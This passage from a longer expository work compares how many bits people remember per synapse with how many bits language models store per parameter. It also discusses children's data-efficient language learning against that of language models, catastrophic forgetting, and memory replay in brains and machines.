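The best-known estimate of how much a person remembers is about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. A language model that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold that much in 500 million parameters, whereas the human cortex has roughly 150 trillion synapses. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people recall less than 10⁻⁵ bits per synapse. Like the measurements on language models, the estimate for people is based on what they can recognise or reproduce, whereas the figure of 4 to 5 bits per synapse is inferred from synapse size. The estimate for people is much less certain than the figures for models. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) say that attempts to measure the capacity of long-term memory have been limited and mainly computational.

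### A billion bits in a lifetime

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember, using methods that don't require counting synapses. Merkle welcomes this approach because a synapse may exist without contributing to memory. One of Landauer's methods used the rates at which people store material in long-term memory and forget it. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years, so a total of 10⁹ bits means keeping about 0.7 bits per waking second.

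*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes two of Landauer's other methods. In one, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. In the other, he converted scores on picture tests into bits. All the methods gave totals of around 10⁹ bits.

Lawrence Hunter published a critique in 1988, and Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities". The distinction between memory contents and capacity matters for any comparison with language models, because the figure of 2 bits per parameter describes a model filled to capacity.

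### Recognising thousands of pictures

Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed people up to 10,000 pictures once each and later asked which of two pictures they had seen. They were right 83% of the time with the full set. Landauer's method converts such a score into bits by supposing that memory gives each picture a random code of b bits. If a new picture happens to have the same code as any of the n old ones, the person has to guess and is right half the time. For a share p of correct answers, the code length is

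b = −log2[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/n)]

For Standing's result, this gives 14.6 bits per picture.

Standing's test didn't require remembering much detail. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the two pictures in each pair were usually quite different, so a short verbal description of the old one could have been enough. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) therefore made the choices harder. Fourteen adults looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each in a five-and-a-half-hour session, then chose between an old picture and a new one in 300 pairs.

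| New picture in the pair | Correct answers | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92% | 13.8 |
| Another object of the same kind | 88% | 2.0 more |
| The same object in another state or pose | 87% | 2.0 more |

The total is 17.8 bits per picture, or 44,500 bits for the whole set. Brady and colleagues calculate that 17.8 bits allow about 228,000 different codes, but this is not the number of pictures a person can remember. They stress that the codes are like addresses and don't describe how the brain stores an image.

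The code length also overstates the information needed to pass the test. Most of the 13.8 bits give thousands of pictures different codes, but a person who only has to say "I saw this" doesn't need to know which of the 2,500 it was. In Landauer's model, a score of 92% means that 16% of new pictures seem familiar. A memory with that error rate needs only log2(1/0.16), or 2.6 bits per picture, by the limit that Guo and Li proved for recognising true statements. Adding the 4 bits of detail gives 6.6 bits per picture, or about 16,600 bits in total.

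During the session, Brady's participants also pressed a key whenever a picture reappeared. They caught about 80% of repeats with 1,023 other pictures in between, and wrongly reported only 1.3% of new pictures as repeats. Guo and Li's formula gives a different estimate for this task, about 4.3 bits per picture, even though the task didn't test memory for details.

People probably remember more about each picture than these tests reveal. Brady and colleagues note that questions about other details would add bits, although the answers would partly overlap. They also found no upper limit on the number of pictures people could remember. But the results may not apply to arbitrary images. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* reports research by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski on whether this large capacity depends on what the objects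 mean to the viewer. *Keeping it real* adds that other memory tests have found smaller capacities, without a significant loss of detail.

### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how many bits an English speaker has to learn about the language itself. For each kind of knowledge, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning.

| Knowledge | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
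|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 554,000 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total bits | 794,000 | 12.5 million | 40.8 million |

The best guess is that people store about 1.5 megabytes of information about their language, or about 1,900 bits for every day of their first 18 years. Syntax contributes very little. To estimate its share, Mollica and Piantadosi counted the possible ways to group the words in each of 111 textbook sentences with different structures. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so knowing the right one takes about 14 bits.

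Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are its least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each with a position in a space of 300 dimensions, and allowed one bit per dimension. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a similar vocabulary of about 42,000 words for a 20-year-old American. Mollica and Piantadosi derived the one bit per dimension by comparing each word's distance to its near neighbours with its distance to remote words. The formula they used gives half a bit when the standard deviation halves, but it should give one bit. Correcting it would double the estimate for meanings to about 24 million bits, which is still within the published range.

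The lower bound uses a counting argument instead. If children were born with all 40,000 concepts, they would only have to learn which word goes with each concept. There are 40,000! ways to do this, so choosing the right one takes 554,000 bits, or 14 per word.

At 2 bits per parameter, 12.5 million bits would fit in about 6 million parameters. A model of this size might still not match an adult's English, because the estimate leaves out which words tend to follow one another, how people use language in context, and everything speakers know about the world beyond the meanings of words.

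### Ten bits per second

A limit on how fast people take in information also limits how much they can remember. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) concluded from measurements of laboratory tasks, games and memory contests that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. A good typist produces ten characters a second, and English text contains only about one bit per character because much of it is predictable. Typing therefore conveys about 10 bits per second. A memory champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled the order. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in 17.7 bits per second. Another competitor memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

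Someone who stored 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would accumulate 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. This is about 32 times Landauer's estimate. The card champion's speed would raise the limit to about 7 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister's table also lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, and the highest of these rates would give about 18 gigabytes.

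*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such rates count only differences that change the outcome of a task, so hitting the right key slightly harder doesn't raise the rate. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They argue, according to Xie and Alanwar, that movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. In The New York Times (2024), Sauerbrei accepted the limit for conscious tasks.

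Zheng and Meister had considered a related objection, that the brain might store far more from the senses than people can report. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to suit the stripes. If a kitten saw only 40 of the 180 degrees of possible angles, learning that restriction perfectly would take only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. This reply works well for general statistics of the visual world, which are similar everywhere in the visual field, but less well for memories of particular faces and places, which don't reduce to a few shared statistics.

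### Bits per synapse

The comparison with synapses also requires a synapse count. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the whole brain and 11.5 to 16 billion neurons for the cortex. A cortical total of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses would mean roughly 9,000 to 13,000 per cortical neuron. That is plausible, but the true number could easily differ by a factor of two or more, so the table uses a wide range.

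| Information remembered | Synapses | Bits per synapse | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 million bits (English only) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 million |
| 10⁹ bits (Landauer) | 10¹³ | 10⁻⁴ | 500 million |
| 10⁹ bits | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 million |
| 10⁹ bits | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 500 million |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits (10 per second for a century) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 billion |
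| 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻³ | 16 billion |

With Landauer's total and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, a language model filled to capacity stores about 300,000 times as much per parameter as a person recalls per synapse. Even the combination of estimates in the table that most favors people leaves a factor of about 600. The storage rate assumed for models matters much less. Storing Landauer's 10⁹ bits would take about 280 million parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter measured with random strings, and a billion at the 1 bit measured after 100 exposures.

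To match 2 bits per synapse, a person would have to retain 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 120,000 bits every second for 80 years.

### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, suggested in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review that large language models may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. He reasoned that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and these models have at most about a trillion, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

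The claim about knowledge is reasonable if it refers to facts that appear in text. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 × 10¹² bits, which is 2,000 times Landauer's estimate. Rare facts lower the density in practice, but even at a tenth of that density, the model would hold 200 times Landauer's estimate, or 6 times as much as the century of uninterrupted learning.

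The claim about connections compares a brain's synapses with a network's parameters, but a network can use one parameter in many connections. A network that recognises images often applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. If it applies 25 weights at 10,000 positions, those 25 parameters make 250,000 connections. Transformers likewise apply the same weights to every token. A brain has no known way to make distant synapses share one stored value, so it may need separate synapses wherever it performs the same operation.

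Primary visual cortex shows how large this effect could be. Zheng and Meister describe it as about 10,000 modules, each analysing its own small patch of the visual field for a complete set of features. If all the modules worked identically, there would be 10,000 synapses for every independent value. But Xie and Alanwar put this area at only 2.2% of the human cortex, so similar repetition would have to be common almost everywhere else to explain the low average.

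A synapse can also correspond to more than one parameter, as in Benna and Fusi's model, where each synapse has several internal variables. Some researchers doubt that brains store memories only in synapses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* lists evidence for this view. In one example, fruit flies that learned to avoid an odour as larvae still avoided it as adults, although the relevant synapses had broken down in between. The paper's proposal that the machinery for reading DNA also stores memories is openly speculative. If it were right, counting synapses would leave out part of the brain's memory.

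### What the human estimates leave out

Landauer's estimate and the picture tests measure memories that people can use to answer questions. They largely omit learned skills such as riding a bicycle, recognising a voice or judging the weight of a cup. They also miss much of the detail in memories of personal events, because experimenters can ask only about the few details they can check.

Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. Xie and Alanwar describe a replication in 22 laboratories in which participants watched a video of a crime. Describing the culprit's face after a 20-minute delay made them 16 percentage points less likely to pick out the right person. One interpretation is that people remember visual details their descriptions fail to capture, and rely on them less after describing the face.

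Nobody knows how many bits these omissions add up to. Even if including them made the total 100 times Landauer's estimate, a person would still recall less than 10⁻³ bits per synapse. To close the whole gap, the brain would have to retain much of what a person perceives without the person being able to report it.

Hinton had raised that possibility in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit. People have about 10¹⁴ synapses but live for only about 10⁹ seconds, so he argued that setting the synapses takes around 10⁵ constraints per second, and that only perception could supply so many. The eyes send enough information. According to Xie and Alanwar, one estimate puts the output of a human retina at about 10⁷ bits per second, and 120,000 is just over 1% of that. But much of the retina's output is repetitive, and there is no evidence that the brain permanently stores new information at anything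 like this rate.

The genome could supply only a small part of the missing information. Zheng and Meister put its contribution at no more than 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ bits per cortical synapse. The genome must therefore wire the brain largely by general rules, which can set up many synapses without adding many bits. Those synapses may be essential for seeing, moving or keeping activity stable. Language models also use weights for purposes other than storing facts, but the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models trained almost entirely on facts.

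### An unfilled memory

A low density shows that an algorithm packs information badly only if the memory is full. A language model with 150 trillion parameters would match the human figure if it had learned only 10⁹ bits, however good its learning method. Experimenters can keep adding facts until a model can't store any more, but nobody has done this with a person.

Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has about 10,000 times as much storage capacity as it could ever need, because its synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes and genes and experience supply only about 5 gigabytes. On this view, evolution had little reason to favour dense storage. But a brain with far more synapses than it needed would waste energy. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. *On the molecular basis of enduring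 memory in neurons* weakens this objection by noting that the energy use of primate brains depends roughly on the number of neurons rather than synapses.

The extra synapses may instead let people learn quickly and keep learning. Brady's participants recognised most of the pictures after seeing each one once, for three seconds, whereas the language models that stored 2 bits per parameter were trained on each fact 1,000 times. Landauer also speculated that having much more hardware than stored information helps people retrieve facts flexibly.

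The number of synapses needed for fast learning depends on how synapses work. In the cascade model described earlier, the number of memories grows as √S/ln S. For 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 375,000 memories, leaving out constants, so a lifetime of experience could strain that capacity. In Benna and Fusi's analysis, the upper limit for reliable recall is about S/100, or 1.5 trillion memories. Someone who formed a new memory every second for 80 years would form only 2.5 billion. If real synapses came close to that limit, fast learning alone would not explain why there are so many of them.

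### Noise, cell loss and the learning rule

A brain also has to recall information using neurons that are unreliable and sometimes die, but Zheng and Meister doubt that this explains why it has so many. They note that a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the whole animal can, and that a fly's brain often has only one neuron of a given type on each side. A small stroke can destroy vision in part of the visual field, so the brain apparently has no backup for one of the most common injuries.

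These are good arguments against duplicate neurons, but a memory doesn't need duplicates to tolerate damage. Kanerva's sparse distributed memory stores each item in 1,000 locations, so losing a few would hardly affect recall, though losing all of them, as might happen in a stroke, would destroy the item. This protection requires storing information at a very low density.

But noise probably doesn't account for the whole difference. A precise reading of one unreliable synapse may take about 1,300 signals. If the brain kept 1,300 copies of every value to avoid waiting for those signals, the density would fall by a factor of 1,300, and a factor of more than 200 would still be unexplained.

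Better learning rules have made a much smaller difference in the simple memory models that theorists can solve exactly, where the best weights store only about 4 to 14 times as much as weights set by a plain Hebbian sum. A poor rule can reduce capacity far more when synapses have limited strength and new memories keep arriving, so Hinton could still be right that gradient descent is the better algorithm. A direct test would train the same artificial network on the same random facts, once by gradient descent and once by a rule that real synapses could follow, then compare the bits stored per parameter.

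## Do people learn more from less data than language models?

Recent language models train on at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears or reads while growing up. People can also remember some facts after a single encounter, whereas a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before its weights store it. It is harder to tell how much of people's advantage comes from a better way of learning, because people and models start with different structure, receive different data and end up knowing different things.

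### Words heard and tokens read

Audio recordings give the most direct counts of the speech around children. For *Growing Up in a Digital World*, researchers recorded 84 two-year-olds, and software counted an average of 17,267 adult words a day, ranging from about 4,000 to 34,000. At the average rate, a child would hear about 32 million words by the age of five.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives wider bounds of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have encountered 400 million words. Other estimates are similar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) cites fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age.

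*Motif 3* (2026) was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are slightly older, were trained on 15.6 trillion and 18 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The table divides the smallest and largest of these figures by Frank's estimates for people.

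| Person | Words | Ratio for 12.5 trillion tokens | Ratio for 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, lower estimate | 6 million | 2.1 million | 5.5 million |
| Age 5, upper estimate | 60 million | 210,000 | 550,000 |
| Age 20, lower estimate | 30 million | 420,000 | 1.1 million |
| Age 20, upper estimate with reading | 400 million | 31,000 | 83,000 |

A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so counting the training text in words would lower these ratios by about a quarter. In 2023, Frank compared people with models trained on 0.5 to 1 trillion tokens and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. Training sets have since grown more than tenfold. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a child who heard 30,000 words a day would need more than 800,000 years to hear even 9 trillion tokens.

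### Models trained on a child's share of words

These ratios measure how much text developers use, which may be far more than a model needs to learn a language. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits models to 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025 it has also limited them to about ten passes through the data (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

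The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgements score 96%. GPT-BERT learns partly by using the text on both sides of a missing word to predict it, which a listener cannot do. The best model that only predicted the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

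Small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow this main-clause rule. In another study that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models barely beat guessing on such questions even after training on 50 million words, about as many as children have heard by around age five, when they reach adult-like grammar.

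The models do even worse on world knowledge. On EWoK, a test of judging which of two everyday scenarios is more plausible, guessing scores 50%. The highest score in the 2026 track for 100 million words was 59.5%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). In the track for 10 million words, the model in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) scored 49%. That model nearly matched the official GPT-BERT model on the BLiMP grammar test (71.2% against 71.7%) with less than half the parameters, so its poor world knowledge is not simply a failure to learn from the text.

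Models trained on real speech from children's homes still have these weaknesses. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on recordings from 20 families. GPT-2 trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67% on a simple grammar test, compared with an average of 55% for models trained on single families. But its world knowledge score stayed at 50%. Bazin and colleagues also found that training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children gave the same BLiMP score as training on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

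In the contest's 100-million-word track, the 2025 winner for language tasks scored 58.4, below the 63.0 of a model based on the previous year's winner. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation. Wilcox (2025) concludes that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, but not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Models therefore don't need most of their trillions of training tokens to learn basic grammar, but children still learn more from the same number of words.

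### Children learn faster as they grow

Children may need less data than language models partly because they get better at learning as they grow. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the fitted model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every exposure counted equally, κ would be 1, and growing 10% older would raise the odds by 10%. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, and even at 10.6, growing 10% older multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

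For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they use words they know to work out new ones. The reports also depend on how well a child can speak, so part of the acceleration may come from better pronunciation rather than better learning.

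### What the word count leaves out

Children take in much more than words. If a retina sends 10⁷ bits per second, as Xie and Alanwar report, a child awake 12 hours a day receives about 8 × 10¹⁴ bits through one eye by the age of five. At 3 bits per token, 33 trillion tokens contain only about 10¹⁴ bits. But much of the visual signal is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be the main explanation for the gap in language.

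Adding pictures hasn't helped small language models much so far. In the 2025 BabyLM results, the best model trained on both pictures and text scored 55.8 on language tasks, against 63.0 for the best text-only model. The models had different designs, which may explain some of the gap. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's experience of handling a cup while a parent talks about it.

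Children can also ask questions and respond to what they hear. BabyLM's interaction track imitates this by having a larger model give feedback to a small one. The 2025 winner scored 54.4, also below the best text-only model. This is weak evidence against the value of conversation, because the feedback consisted of marks for stories, which are not much like a parent's replies. However, Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people whose adults rarely speak directly to young children.

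Evolution gives children a starting point too. Frank's 2023 article mentions innate expectations about objects and people, and brain wiring that makes certain things easy to learn. But the genome is far too small to set each synapse, as explained earlier. Its 6 × 10⁹ bits (about 3 billion letters with four options each) also have to specify the rest of the body.

However, a useful bias can take few bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that all of English syntax amounts to about 700 bits, and a general learning rule could be similarly short. The genome is therefore too small to specify a brain already full of facts, but it could encode an innate preference for certain grammars. As Bazin and colleagues stress, the poor results of small models don't prove that such a preference exists, because another model design might learn the same grammar without it.

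The ratio also doesn't account for how much more a model learns. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could store 3.2 × 10¹² bits, or about 0.1 bits per training token. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that a person learns 12.5 million bits about English by the age of 18. Frank's rates imply 22 to 216 million words by then, or 0.06 to 0.6 bits per word. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the model's is an upper limit and the person's covers only language. Still, they suggest that models need so much text partly because they learn so many facts.

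Results from the two DeepSeek-V4 models support the same conclusion. The models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, but one has 284 billion parameters and the other 1.6 trillion. The larger model scored 55% on a test of rare facts and the smaller one 30%, but they scored almost the same on a broad reasoning test (87.5% and 86.9%).

### Learning a single fact

People can learn some facts in one session. In 1997, the psychologists Lori Markson and Paul Bloom showed unfamiliar objects to adults and to three- and four-year-olds. They called one object a "koba" and mentioned that another had been a present from an uncle. A month later, both groups picked out the right objects much more often than they would have by chance. But such experiments test a few distinctive facts, and people forget much of what they hear only once.

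A language model also learns something each time it sees a fact, but usually very little. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The probability of the right answer jumped immediately after the training step that contained a fact, then fell as training continued. The gain was largest for the original wording, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for questions that required combining facts.

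Suppose a fact has 1,000 possible answers, so the model needs about 10 bits to identify the right one. If each encounter leaves a lasting gain of 0.1 bits, learning the fact takes 100 encounters. If each gain fades completely before the next encounter, the model never learns it. This helps explain why capacity is only half as large after 100 exposures as after 1,000. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on 39.3 billion tokens to memorise a dataset of 60 million tokens, or about 655 passes.

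How often a fact appears in training doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over intervals of 20,000 training steps. Models learned 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times in an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared at least 1,000 times.

A model can use a new fact at once if the fact is in its context, the text it is currently processing. If a prompt states that Anna works in Oslo, attention can carry "Oslo" to where it is needed without changing the weights. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model can process a million tokens this way, roughly what a child hears in a month by the upper estimate. But the model keeps this information only in its activations, so it loses the fact when the text is gone, unless another program saves the fact and supplies it again.

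Language models need a lot of training before they can learn from context. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability didn't emerge reliably in BabyLM models. They cite evidence that the attention patterns behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least six times the upper estimate of the number of words a 20-year-old has encountered.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

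A larger training step could teach a model a fact more quickly, but it would also do more damage to other facts. In the earlier example of a linear memory, the keys for Kenya and Japan had an overlap of 0.8. If training corrects the answer for Kenya by adding a vector e to it, the matrix changes by the outer product of e and Kenya's key, which also adds 0.8e to the answer for Japan. Training can repair this damage and find weights that suit both countries if it keeps alternating between them, but the damage remains if Japan no longer appears.

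Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they then trained it only on adding two, it quickly forgot the first set of sums.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains forgetting through changes to individual features. New training can turn one feature's vector towards another's, which increases their overlap. It can also shorten a feature's vector, which the paper calls fading. For example, two vectors of length 1 with an overlap of 0.5 each have a feature capacity of 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, while the capacity of the second rises to 0.94. A feature can also keep its capacity but move away from the direction that later layers read. Adjusting those layers can correct this, but it cannot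 restore lost capacity.

In Masip and colleagues' toy model, gradient descent moves a feature only if the new task activates it, though weight decay may shrink unused features. Features that two tasks use in conflicting ways are at the greatest risk of being forgotten. When Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in turn, it forgot more if the tasks activated the same features. Adding readouts or layers increased forgetting further.

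They then trained a transformer to classify images, two categories at a time. Its accuracy on earlier categories fell, but the overlap between important features hardly changed. Rebuilding the readout restored accuracy on the first pair of categories but helped only slightly with the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. This was one small network, and its features were estimated with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Overlap increased more in a second experiment, where the network had to choose among all the categories it had learned.

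### Fast and slow learning in the brain

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain limits this kind of forgetting with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, using sparse patterns of activity that overlap little. The cortex learns slowly, changing its synapses a little at a time to find what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences so the cortex can learn them gradually, mixed with older knowledge.

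They illustrated the idea with a network that knew facts about plants and animals, including that birds can fly. When they taught it only about penguins, which swim but don't fly, it learned about them quickly, but this disrupted what it knew about other animals. Mixing penguins with the earlier examples slowed the learning but preserved the network's old knowledge.

Evidence from brain damage supports this kind of division. In 1953, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form lasting memories of new events, but he remembered much of his childhood. Researchers still disagree about whether detailed memories of events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

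Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported evidence for replay in 1994. They recorded rats' hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt the short bursts of activity in which much of this replay occurs. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats given the same pulses at other times. This is good evidence that the bursts help memory, although the pulses disrupted all the activity in them, not only the replay of the maze. Replay also occurs while animals are awake, when it may help them plan.

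### Copying replay in machines

The simplest way to imitate replay is to save old examples and mix them with new ones. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, published in 2015, trained on random samples from its last million experiences and did much worse without this replay. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues also used old examples when they continued training a language model with 10 billion parameters on a mix of 95% new text and 5% old text. With a suitable learning rate, it matched a model trained on all the data from the start.

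Saved text is a perfect record outside the network, whereas a brain has to replay experiences from its own synapses. Hanul Shin and colleagues came closer to what a brain does in 2017 by training a second network to generate examples that resembled the old data. Generating realistic images is difficult, so Gido van de Ven and colleagues (2020) instead replayed the activity of a network's inner layers, which worked better on complex images.

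Other researchers copy the fast-learning half of the system. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) examines whether a model trained on 50 million words of the kind a child might meet handles the grammar of rare words better when it can retrieve stored text. This kind of memory can store a new fact without slow learning, but the fact stays outside the model's weights unless later training transfers it.

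### Does fast learning require spare capacity?

A memory system can be both fast and dense if it eventually stops learning. The Willshaw network, for example, needs only one exposure to each pair of patterns, yet it comes fairly close to the counting limit. Speed and density conflict when learning continues and new memories overwrite old ones. Benna and Fusi's design largely avoids this conflict in theory, but it requires more complex synapses.

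Gradient descent seems to take longer when a network has to store information more densely. Song and Ye's small transformers took far longer to memorise random answers when the answers filled more of the models' capacity. The work on features suggests that this is because a network with more room can more easily represent new facts with features that old facts don't use. But training also has to keep those features separate.

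This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that people recall so few bits per synapse because the spare capacity lets them learn quickly. But brains differ from language models in so many ways that we can't infer the cause from this comparison.

Existing knowledge can also make learning faster. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues taught rats over several weeks where to find differently flavoured foods in an arena. The rats then learned two new flavours and their places in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. The cortex can apparently learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. The children in Frank's study also learned words faster as their vocabularies grew. Song and Ye's networks slowed down as they filled up, but they were memorising random answers, so learning one answer didn't help them learn another.
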